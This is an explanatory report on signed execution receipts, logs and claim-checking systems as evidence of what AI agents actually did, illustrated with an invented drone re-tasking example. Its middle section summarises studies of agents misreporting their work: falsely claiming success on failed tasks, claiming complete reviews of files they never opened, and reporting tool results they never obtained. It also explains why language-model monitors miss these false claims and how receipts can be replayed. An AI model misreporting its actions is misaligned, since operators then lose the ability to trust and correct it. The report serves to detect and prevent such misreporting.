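# Execution logs and signed receipts as evidence of what an AI agent did

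## What is a signed execution receipt, and how does it differ from an agent's report?

A signed execution receipt is a record of one action that an AI agent took through software, such as a database write or a command to a machine. The agent is a language model that requests these actions, known as tool calls, and then reports in words what it did. Software outside the model writes the receipt and signs it with a cryptographic key that the agent does not hold. Anyone can check the agent's report against the receipt, which the agent could not have forged.

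This use of the word "receipt" is recent. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) identifies it in several projects from 2024 to 2026, which differ over what a receipt contains and who signs it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) and *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) each propose a format as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force that expires after six months and is not a standard.

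### How a tool call works

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or steer an aircraft. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, starts from the rule that the model "never runs anything on its own".

The developer gives the model a list of tools and the form that each tool's input must take. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The runtime, which is the program around the model, reads this request and either carries out the operation itself or forwards the request to another system, the receiving service. The runtime then adds the result to the conversation, and the model either requests another tool or writes its answer.

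The developer's own code usually runs the tool, though Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search. Either way, the model receives the tool's description and result, but never the code that ran. If a tool returns "OK" by mistake, nothing in that exchange would reveal the mistake to the model.

The answer at the end of the cycle is new text. According to Anthropic's companion guide *Handle tool calls*, the model uses the result to continue generating its response. The basic cycle has no step that copies the result into the response or compares the two. The model may therefore paraphrase the result well, get a number wrong, or state that it completed a call it never requested.

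*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) gives the example of an agent reporting "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". A user who believes this also believes that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three messages, and that the subject lines mention a deadline, though the model may have inferred the deadline from the text. Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. The paper's list of typical errors also includes reporting "nothing found" when the tool returned something and citing a web page that the agent never fetched.

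### One order and six accounts of it

The rest of this report uses an invented example. An agent in a headquarters is instructed to move a surveillance drone from its current search area, A, to a new one, B. A moment later, the agent reports "drone re-tasked" to the operator, the person who gives it tasks and acts on its reports.

Up to six accounts of this order could exist. The first is the agent's sentence, which identifies neither the aircraft nor the area. The runtime's log holds the request as the model wrote it and the result that came back. If the headquarters routes its tool calls through a gateway, a program placed between the agent and its tools, the gateway's log holds the request as it passed through. The drone control service, the receiving service here, can issue a receipt for the command it received and the answer it gave. The aircraft transmits telemetry, including its position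 and heading. The last is imagery from the aircraft's camera, in which an analyst may or may not recognise area B.

These accounts can disagree at any point. If the model wrote its sentence without issuing a request, no other record supports it, and telemetry and imagery still show area A. If the gateway refused the request, the two logs contain the request, but the control service has nothing to issue a receipt for. The service may also accept the order and issue a valid receipt, but the aircraft, short of fuel, turns for home, so telemetry contradicts the report. An error is harder to detect if the model copied the coordinates wrongly. The service and aircraft both comply and the machine records all agree, so someone can find the error only by comparing them with the original instruction.

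### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Three cryptographic tools turn an ordinary record into one that other people can check.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a hash function as one that maps input of any length to output of a fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, or two inputs that produce the same output. A small change in the data produces a quite different hash. In an example from xkumakichi, the hash of the word hello begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of the same word inside quotation marks begins with 5aa762ae.

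Someone who stored the hash of an order in a safe place can recompute it later to see whether the order has changed. But computing a hash requires no key, so anyone who alters a record can also replace a hash stored beside it, and that hash doesn't prove who wrote either one. Hashing is also a poor way to hide a guessable value, as xkumakichi points out, because anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. If area B is one of a few hundred known grid squares, an adversary can hash them all to find it.

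A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key to the computation. The NIST draft *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024) describes the variety that recurs in this literature, in which the same secret key produces and verifies the code. A correct code proves to anyone with the key that some keyholder computed it over exactly these data. But anyone who can check a code can also make one. If the headquarters and the drone control service share a key, the headquarters can trust a code that it knows it did not write, but a board of inquiry cannot tell which of the two wrote it. If the board obtains the key to check the code, the board could have written it too.

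A digital signature removes this difficulty by using a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key and keeps it secret. Anyone, including the board of inquiry, can check the signature with the public key, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. According to NIST, a properly made signature provides evidence of the source, evidence that the data have not changed, and support for deciding later whether a given party really signed. Of the three tools, only the signature lets an outsider check a record without gaining the power to forge it.

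The checker needs the right public key. A forger can sign a false receipt with a new private key and enclose the matching public key, and the check will succeed. Farley therefore requires the checker to get the public key from outside the receipt, for instance from a configuration file or an authenticated web address, and considers a signature checked against an enclosed key worse than no signature because it gives "false assurance". A thief who steals the private key can also sign receipts, so a signature is evidence that someone used the key, but that person may not be its owner.

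In practice, the word "signed" is used more loosely than in these definitions. NabaOS, the system Basu built, issues what the paper calls signed receipts, but their "signature" field contains a MAC. The runtime both creates and checks the MAC and never shows the model the key. This is enough to stop the model from inventing a receipt, but it would not be enough for an outside inspector.

### The parts of a receipt

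A simple receipt from the drone control service could have six fields.

| Field | Content in the drone example | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `retask_drone` | See which operation the service received |
| Hash of the input | Fingerprint of the aircraft's number and the boundaries of area B | Recompute it from the order that the headquarters kept |
| Hash of the output | Fingerprint of the service's reply | Compare it with the reply in the runtime's log |
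| Status | success | Tell a completed call from an error or a refusal |
| Time | 14:32:06 UTC | Place the call before or after other events |
| Signature | A value computed from the five fields above with the service's private key | Check origin and integrity with the public key |

Sello, Figuera's protocol, uses a similar receipt, which the receiving service signs after performing or refusing the action. Sello's receipt records the type of action instead of the tool name and adds an identifier for the agent.

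The two hashes keep the receipt small and the details of the order out of it, but a checker needs the original data to use them. A checker can test whether a given location matches the input hash, but can't work out from the hash alone where the drone went. Both sides must also format the data identically before hashing, because the same values in a different order would produce a different hash. Farley and xkumakichi both prescribe a standard form that sorts the fields and strips the spaces. In xkumakichi's format, a call that returned nothing still gets an output hash, the hash of empty data, so that a checker can distinguish "no output" from a missing field.

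The status field is the most likely to mislead. Figuera allows "success", "error" and "denied", while in xkumakichi's format the field is true if the call met the agent's own criterion of success. NabaOS has no status field, but it records a count of results and selected facts from them. A drone control service might write "success" when it accepts a command, when it transmits it, or when the aircraft acknowledges it. A reader who doesn't know which of these it means can learn little from it. The time also deserves some caution, because it comes from the signer's own clock, and Figuera notes that a compromised service can backdate it.

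The signature protects only the fields used to compute it. In Basu's paper, the formula for signing a NabaOS receipt covers the receipt's identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time, but not the result count or the facts, although Basu writes that any change to the count would invalidate the receipt. Someone could therefore change a count from 3 to 5 and the receipt would still pass verification. Only a person who had the raw output and checked it against the output hash would notice. In xkumakichi's format, the signed part identifies the tool only by name, so if a live drone control system and a training simulator shared a tool name, the receipt would not show which one was used.

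### Logs, receipts and decision receipts

A plain execution log is a time-ordered list of executed actions, written by software such as the runtime. It may be entirely accurate, but a reader has to trust whoever keeps it. This is usually the host, the organisation that runs the agent and its infrastructure. Farley's reason for a signed format is that a compromised or malicious host can silently alter or omit entries. A signed receipt can pass through untrusted parties, and any change made along the way will be detectable.

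Some records called receipts are only agent reports with a signature on them. In xkumakichi's draft format, the basic record carries the agent's own signature, and a second signature from the party that delegated the task is recommended. Without the second signature, the draft treats the record as the agent's claim alone. A later section discusses how much a different signer helps.

A decision receipt is a signed record that a call was allowed or refused. Farley's main format is a decision receipt. A gateway checks the request against a policy and signs the outcome ("allow", "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval"), and the receipt can include a hash of the policy that applied. An "allow" receipt, in the draft's words, "records permission, not performance". In the drone example, the gateway could sign "allow" at 14:32:05 and the link to the control service could fail a second later. A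 reviewer who had only that receipt might wrongly conclude that the order went out. A reviewer may also wrongly conclude that the gateway blocked an action because no execution receipt for it exists. Farley asks deployments that need a record that the call was executed to issue a second receipt after the call returns.

Decision receipts are still useful. When a gateway refuses a call, the request never reaches the receiving service, so the gateway's record may be the only evidence outside the runtime that the agent attempted it.

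### Four questions about a record

A signature shows whether a record is authentic, meaning that it comes from the system named in it, as long as the checker has the right public key and the signer has kept the private key safe.

A signature check shows both who signed a receipt and whether an outsider has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the signer has replaced it. A control service can write a different receipt later and sign it with the same key, and the new version will pass the check. Ruling this out requires some way to fix the first version in place, such as a chain of hashes or a log that outside parties watch.

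Completeness is harder to check because the checker doesn't have the missing records. Figuera describes a log that returns ten receipts when twenty exist. Each of the ten passes every test, and nothing in them shows that the other ten exist. An agent that sent the drone to area B and then on to area C could produce a valid receipt for only the first order.

A valid receipt also does not prove that the recorded action had its intended effect. Basu acknowledges that a receipt remains valid when a tool returns wrong data, and xkumakichi acknowledges that even two signatures do not establish that a record is true. The control service's receipt can be authentic, unaltered and part of a complete set even if the drone is still circling over area A.

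## How often do agents report work that system records contradict?

A false success is an agent's claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents make such claims, mostly in customer service and software development. Their figures for false or misleading reports range from 3% to 80%. Much of that spread comes from the denominators, which are failed runs in some studies and all runs, individual claims, or user complaints in others. A higher percentage in one study therefore doesn't mean that its agents were less honest.

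### False success on failed tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In this benchmark, agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The benchmark compares the final state of the system with the state the task required, so the ground truth does not depend on anything the agent wrote.

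Advani then used text patterns to sort the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs. A phrase such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success unless the message also contained an admission such as "I cannot". By this measure, 36% of the failed runs ended with a false claim of success, 44% ended with an honest admission, and the rest were unclear. Human labels agreed with the text patterns in 91.5% of 200 cases.

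False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail (the paper's introduction gives a wider range, 44–52%), but only 3% in telecom. Only the agent can change the system in the airline and retail tasks, while in telecom the simulated customer can also act on it and see whether a repair worked. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the telecom figure is based on 15 cases and the telecom tasks may differ from the others in other ways.

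The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents write code to operate simulated personal apps for email, payments and shopping. The agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database field, so their reports need no interpretation. Automated tests check the state of the apps. Agents reported "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had an explicit status. But the models were much older (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), and Advani excluded runs that stopped without a status and two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish.

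Both figures are shares of failed runs, but an operator who reads "drone re-tasked" doesn't know whether the run failed. The operator needs to know how often claims of success are false, which can be roughly estimated from Advani's counts. If every successful tau2-bench run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of success claims were false. In the AppWorld runs the figure is about 71%, largely because those agents failed most of their tasks.

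### Why language-model judges missed false successes

Hosts often monitor agents by having a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 295 of the tau2-bench runs. Each judge's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best score was 0.64, and no judge scored above 0.63 even when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

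The judges took confident closing language as evidence of completion. Advani also had them compare failed runs in which the agent claimed success with failed runs in which it admitted failure. An unbiased judge would have scored the two groups alike, but the judges consistently rated the agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed.

The agent's wording was only part of the problem. When Advani removed all of the agent's prose and left only the customer's requests and the tool results, the best score was still 0.61. The AppWorld judges saw only a list of calls, with no closing message to mislead them, but they treated a long, complex list as a sign of success. GPT-4o reached 0.54 when told explicitly that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with this hint than without it. A language model that has the record of an agent's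 actions may therefore still not use it well.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) corrupted one argument in an agent's first tool call and measured how many more answers came out wrong. The increase was 22 percentage points when a program checked the calls, the resulting state and the reported values, but 2.5 points when three language-model judges did the grading. The judges had a description of the task but not the correct answer.

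A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did better than Advani's judges. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, though, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline tasks and applied it to retail, or vice versa.

More recent judges can do better if they check one claim at a time. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra compared each claim in a report with the transcript, using a list of typical errors. It caught 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. With only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%. These annotators also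 worked from the transcripts, whereas Advani's ground truth came from the final state of the system, so the result doesn't show that Astra would catch a false success that leaves no trace in the transcript.

### Claims of a complete review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6. Each agent had to review collections of 100 or more files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. Every collection fitted within the models' input limits, and nothing obstructed the work. The ground truth was the text that the tools returned to the agent, and a file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in that text.

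Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs (35.9% of all runs) and said nothing about the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete runs. In runs with a false claim, agents missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% in runs where they touched every file.

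In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers required agents to delegate part of the review to other agents. Explicit overclaims fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs, mainly because fewer reviews were incomplete. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so the agents had not become more candid about gaps.

The benchmark has only five tasks, which the researchers developed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They made the collections large and intricate partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower for short tasks.

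### Reports from everyday work

Studies of real sessions avoid artificial tasks but have weaker ground truth. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from coding sessions that developers had agreed to publish and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. They counted not only false claims of success but any claim about the work that the transcript contradicts or does not support, including a wrong explanation of a bug in an otherwise successful repair.

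Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting by the agent. This is a share of objections, not sessions, and it excludes false claims that the developer believed or corrected without comment.

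*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence, because it relies on Reddit posts that nobody checked against logs. Of the 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in these posts, 679 (10.3%) concerned agents that misrepresented their own actions. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, how often a failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many participants had encountered it. Participants rated misrepresentation as both serious and hard to notice, so complaints may well understate it.

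### Do newer models report more accurately?

Some of these studies ran older and newer models from the same company on the same tasks, but none was designed to compare generations, so the evidence is indirect. In Advani's tau2-bench runs, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

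Smyth and colleagues found that when a review was incomplete, the more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were about as likely to mislead as the weaker ones. They note that OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

In sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, Tang and colleagues found that objections became less frequent overall, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. *CodeActionBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from robot manipulation. Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, compared with 34.2% and 26.8% for two set-ups with Opus. Newer models may well make fewer false claims of success simply because they fail less often, and there is little evidence that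 they report their remaining failures more honestly.

### Which false claims a tool record would expose

A record of tool calls is most useful for catching claims about actions that never ran, because the receipt that should support the claim would be missing. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0–42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The study tested thirteen older models, such as GPT-4o, with simulated tools. Much of the problem came from the runtime, which accepted a final answer written in the same output as a tool request and never executed the request. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that claimed to have sent a message or completed a booking without making the call.

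*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents sometimes report a value that a failed tool never returned, and that adding one sentence to the prompt giving them a way to report failure reduced this by an order of magnitude. A log of the tool's output would expose the invented value, but a hash of the output alone would not.

The taxonomy by Yang and colleagues best indicates how many false claims fall outside these groups. They classified 339 claims that an agent admitted or corrected after a user challenged them. They did not test receipts, so the last column of the table is an inference from their cases.

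| Type of claim | Share of claims | Example | What a tool record could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported action | 3.8% | The agent said it had added a tooltip to a button but had added only the supporting import | The missing edit |
| Misreported quantity or check result | 9.4% | The agent reported "All clean" from output that it had filtered | The error, if the record keeps the full output |
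| Evidence from the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy on the basis of a check of the old one | The mismatch, if the record identifies the version |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository | Usually only that a real action succeeded |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent named a cause that it had not isolated | Usually nothing |

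Some claims have more than one label, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The first three rows cover at most 21.5% of the claims, so for work of this kind, even complete receipts with readable outputs would directly contradict only about a fifth of the false claims. Receipts that only list actions would contradict about 4%. These shares are approximate because the sample contains only problems that a user noticed and the agent acknowledged.

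Logs could contradict a much larger share of false claims when the claims are about the action itself. A complete log of opened files would refute nearly every explicit overclaim that Smyth and colleagues counted, since the agents claimed to have read files they never opened. In AppWorld, false successes typically came from runs that read data repeatedly and changed little or nothing. A reader of the log who knew that the task required a change could spot the missing call. Advani does not report how many false successes lacked such a call and how many made the wrong one, so the share that logs could expose in those tasks is unknown.

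When the action did run, a valid receipt can make a false claim look better supported. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of multi-device tasks, describes agents that checked only that a file existed or a command had returned successfully, when the contents or settings were wrong. A receipt would confirm the same facts. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) includes an agent that accepted a forged success response without checking the order. To catch such errors, someone has to define the required end state and compare the system's actual state with it, as tau2-bench does. In the drone example, that means checking whether the aircraft is over area B.

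## How is an agent's claim checked against the record?

To check the sentence "drone re-tasked", software has to pick out the factual claim, find the record that should support it, and compare the two. NabaOS, which Basu built, does this while the agent is still working and attaches the result to the agent's answer.

### From tool call to checked claim

The NabaOS runtime executes each tool call itself. A small program written for that tool then extracts selected facts from the result by fixed rules. For an email search, these might be the senders, the subject lines and the number of messages. For a drone control service, a developer would have to choose to extract the aircraft's number, the search area and the service's answer. The runtime puts these facts into the receipt and authenticates the receipt with its secret key.

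The model then receives the user's request, the raw tool output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key. An added instruction requires it to label each factual claim in its answer with a type and the identifier of the supporting receipt. Basu took the types from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified knowledge by its source. The main rules are listed below, with examples from the drone case.

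| Type of claim | Example | What the runtime checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | "The control service accepted the order for drone 7" | The cited receipt exists, its authentication code is correct, and its count and facts match the claim |
| Inference | "Drone 7 should reach area B by 15:00" | The facts behind the inference appear in a receipt |
| Absence | "No other aircraft is in area B" | The cited call returned no results |
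| Outside source | "The weather service forecasts fog" | The agent fetched that source |
| No evidence | "Area B is usually quiet" | Nothing; the runtime flags the claim as unverifiable |

The rule for inferences is much weaker than the rule for observations. If a receipt contains the drone's position and speed, the claim about 15:00 passes even if the model got the arithmetic wrong. The rule for absence can also pass unsupported claims. An agent that searched the wrong grid square for other aircraft would get an empty result, and its claim that area B is clear would pass.

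The user sees the answer with a rating for each claim or paragraph, from "Fully Verified" down to "Unreliable" or "Ungrounded". A host can set the runtime to block an answer that contradicts its receipts or only to warn about it. When the model leaves out the labels, the runtime treats the whole answer as ungrounded. Claude models included them about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. Without labels, the runtime can still catch a number that differs from the receipt or a claim of "nothing found" when the tool returned something.

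The runtime cannot issue receipts for calls to tools it does not control, such as when an agent browses the web on its own. In these cases, NabaOS fetches the cited pages again and repeats any calculations, which takes 200–500 milliseconds. This tests the claim but does not show what the agent did.

### How well does the check work?

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted error and 600 were clean. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative, a classifier trained on features of the answer, detected 68% and wrongly flagged 10%. Even a 4% false-alarm rate can create a lot of work where false claims are rare.

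| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Inferences stated as facts are harder to catch because the check relies partly on the model to label them as inferences. The detection rate for invented calls is surprisingly low, since looking up a receipt that does not exist should fail every time. The software probably misses some claims before the lookup. Each of the six types had 200 cases, so the overall detection rate should equal their average, 87.2%. The reported 91% looks slightly too high.

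These results are weak evidence of how the check performs on real errors. A single author designed the check, the types of error and the method of planting them, and the receipt's count field is well suited to catching an answer altered from "3 emails" to "5 emails". In the coding sessions described in the previous section, most false claims overstated what a real action had achieved, and the benchmark has no category for such claims. Basu acknowledges that a model trained to deceive could label its inferences as tool output. NabaOS also has no defence against wrong data from a tool, which accounted for most of the 1.3% of "Fully Verified" claims that were false.

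Sauron, a later system described in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence that checking claims one by one can work. It grades an agent's work after the agent has finished, with access to the record of calls and the final state of the system the agent acted on. One language model proposes claims about what happened, each with a pointer to its source. A separate component fetches the source, compares exact values mechanically, and passes matters of interpretation to another model call, which sees only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron's list of accepted evidence is called a receipt, but nobody signs it.

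The researchers tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out. People had judged whether the agent met each of 2,586 requirements across these tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as its underlying model, Sauron found 97% of the unmet requirements and was right about 94% of those it marked as unmet. These two rates combine into an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Sauron scored 0.96, while a judge that read only the agent's final response never scored above 0.70 with any of eight models.

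In a second test, the researchers planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean run. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. Some of the faults were writes that silently failed, so the record showed the action but the system had not changed. Sauron separated these perfectly from the clean runs. Two rival judges, given the full record of calls, flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones. Sanayei and colleagues attribute the difference to Sauron's comparison of the actions with the final state. All the runs came from one agent. Each check took about 30 seconds, so the method is better suited to reviewing runs afterward than to answering an operator who is waiting.

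### What zero-knowledge proofs prove instead

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. It can show that an output came from running a declared language model on a given input while keeping the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, secret. Basu objects that a model can correctly compute a false statement. In the drone example, the proof would show that the model produced the words "drone re-tasked", but not that the control service received an order. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), such a proof also shows only that some set of private weights gives this output on the public architecture, so the weights could be computationally trivial. Basu also objects that the proofs take minutes per query. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for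 one run of Llama-2-7B with the zkLLM system. The published systems that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares take about 0.02–0.9 seconds per token (a word or part of a word), so a 500-token answer would take between 10 seconds and 7.5 minutes. These proofs are useful when a customer suspects that a provider has swapped in a cheaper model, and a host could combine them with receipts.

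### A valid receipt beside the wrong claim

A receipt can be valid without supporting the claim it accompanies. This could happen in ZeroClaw, an agent runtime that uses Basu's idea. According to its documentation, *Tool Receipts*, the runtime computes an authentication code over each call and its result, then appends the code to the text that the model reads. The model cannot compute a new code but can repeat an old one. An agent that sent drone 7 to area B in the morning could falsely claim in the afternoon to have sent it again, and present the morning's receipt as support. The code would still verify unless the runtime had restarted since the morning, because a restart changes the key. Without a restart, only the time in the receipt would show that it was for the earlier call.

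Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this weakness. They study agents that answer questions from documents, where an auditor may have a valid citation and a valid log of the run. Someone can still attach the citation to another claim, or the claim to another run, without damaging either record. Their solution is one hash that covers the claim, its source and the execution together. In simplified form, with ‖ meaning "joined end to end":

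joint hash = H(execution ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ evidence ‖ manifest)

Here H is the hash function. "Execution" is a hash of every recorded event up to and including the answer, in order. "Claim" is a hash of the claim's exact words, and "position" gives the event and the characters where those words appear. "Evidence" is a hash of the list of cited passages. "Manifest" is a hash that identifies the run and the version of the sources it used.

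The checker extracts the text at the given position in the recorded answer and compares it with the claim in the receipt. It then rereads the cited passage and recomputes the hash of the events, followed by the joint hash. If someone has moved the receipt to a different claim, at least one of these values should change. In the drone example, the source passage would be the control service's reply, and the morning's receipt would fail against the afternoon's run because the events and the answer are different.

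Hu and colleagues tested ten kinds of substitution, such as swapping the claim, the source passage, the run or the document version, 128 times each. The joint scheme detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions and wrongly rejected 0.31% of valid receipts. A citation stored beside an independent log detected only 18% of receipts moved to another claim. Adding a shared run number to both raised this to 23%, compared with 99% for the joint scheme. The run number caught 95% of swaps between runs, but it cannot distinguish two claims made in the same run. When the researchers removed the link between the receipt and the exact words of the answer, detection of swapped claims fell to 3%.

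The scheme assumes that whoever controls the recording software is honest, because that person could invent events and compute a matching joint hash. Hu and colleagues state this assumption and suggest signed logs or hardware attestation when it does not hold. They did not test commands to machines.

### Integrity and support

Hu and colleagues judge integrity and support separately. Integrity means that the claim, source and execution are the ones originally recorded together. Support means that the source backs the claim. A receipt can pass the integrity check even when its claim is unsupported, because the agent may have misread the source from the start.

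In a demonstration based on 16 valid receipts, the checker rejected all 144 receipts with structural changes, such as an altered hash, quotation or order of events. Another 16 trials used misleading claims that shared enough words with the cited passage, and the checker accepted all of them. It counted a claim as supported if at least half its words appeared in the passage, ignoring one-character words. If the control service reported "drone 4 left area A", the claim "drone 7 reached area B" would pass, because "drone" and "area" match and only "reached" does not.

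A stricter rule also compares numbers, names and times, and checks for opposites such as "reached" and "left". On 384 pairs of claims and passages that human annotators had judged, the simple rule accepted 32% of the unsupported claims and the stricter rule 7%. The stricter rule also rejected slightly more of the supported claims, 15% compared with 11%. A checker that checked only that the receipt was valid accepted 94% of the unsupported claims, so a display that marked every claim with a valid receipt as "verified" would have approved nearly all of them.

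### Three false reports about the drone

Suppose the operator orders drone 7 sent to area B, and the agent reports "drone re-tasked" without having sent the order. If the agent cites no receipt, NabaOS marks the claim as ungrounded. If it invents a receipt identifier, the lookup fails. An old but genuine receipt would pass both the lookup and the authentication check, so the checker must also use a joint hash, or at least an order number and a time, to confirm that the receipt belongs to this order. A missing receipt does not quite prove that the agent sent nothing, since the receipt may have been lost. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts for claims about agent evaluations: pass, invalid and inconclusive. In that paper, withholding one receipt from an otherwise complete set of 30 changed the verdict on completeness to inconclusive.

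If the agent sent the order to drone 4 by mistake, the control service accepts it and issues a valid receipt. The report "drone re-tasked" doesn't identify the aircraft, so it doesn't contradict the receipt. Even the more precise report "drone 4 re-tasked" would pass, because NabaOS compares claims with receipts and never with the user's instruction. To find the error, the checker also needs the original instruction. It can then compare the aircraft number in the instruction with the one in the receipt or, if the receipt contains only a hash of the input, compare hashes.

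The control service may also receive the correct order and refuse it, perhaps because another headquarters has reserved area B. The call still produces a receipt, so software that checks only for a receipt would confirm the agent's false report. A status field of "denied" would expose it, but NabaOS receipts have no such field, so the program that extracts facts from the service's reply would have to include the refusal among them. In all three cases, the check depends on what someone decided in advance to record and compare.

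### A status display without the agent's prose

An operator who only needs to know what happened to the order may not need the agent's sentence. Software can fill a status display directly from the receipts, which leaves no sentence from the agent to check for errors. The display needs more than a single "done" state. *Work Agents* (2026), an overview of such systems, distinguishes four states. An action is attempted when the agent issues it, accepted when the other system acknowledges the call, committed when its effect appears in that system's state, and verified when the effect has also passed a check against what the task required. For the drone, a receipt from the control service could support "accepted 14:32:06", but the display should show "verified" only after a check finds the right aircraft searching area B.

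*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) applies the same principle to figures in text. The model writes each number with a tag that points to an entry in a dataset. The display software compares the number with the entry under a stated rule, such as an exact match or permitted rounding, and adds a verification mark if they match. It ignores any tick or "verified" that the model types. A number without a tag gets no mark, even if it is correct. Solatorio warns that readers may take a mark beside one number as a guarantee of the whole answer.

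*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a prototype that displays the desired value of each item beside the value observed in the application. Even if the agent reports that a task is complete, the task closes only after a separate model call confirms the result from a new screenshot. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly, and took about 2.2 times as long. The difference is too small to show much, and the same model served as agent and verifier, so both could make the same mistake. In a separate measure of trust, 37 participants trusted TaskVM more than a chat interface, even though the researchers had made the outcomes identical. Such a display can therefore raise trust without improving the work, which is a risk if the records behind it are poor.

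### A gate before the next action

A gate is software that blocks an agent's next action until the required receipts are present and valid. For example, an agent might be about to tell a patrol that drone 7 is watching area B. If the agent's claim that it re-tasked the drone were false, the message would put people at risk. The gate would hold the message until it had a receipt showing drone 7 over area B.

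An anonymous proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation of Tool Responses for Gating Autonomous Agent Actions* (2026), describes the procedure. The tool service signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the response, the caller's identity, the time and a nonce, which is a number meant to be used once. The agent forwards this receipt with its next request. The gate checks the signature, confirms that the receipt is recent and concerns the right resource, and records the nonce so that nobody can reuse the receipt. For a serious action, it can require receipts from several independent tools. The gate would reject the morning's receipt for drone 7 as too old, and also as a repeat if the agent had already used it.

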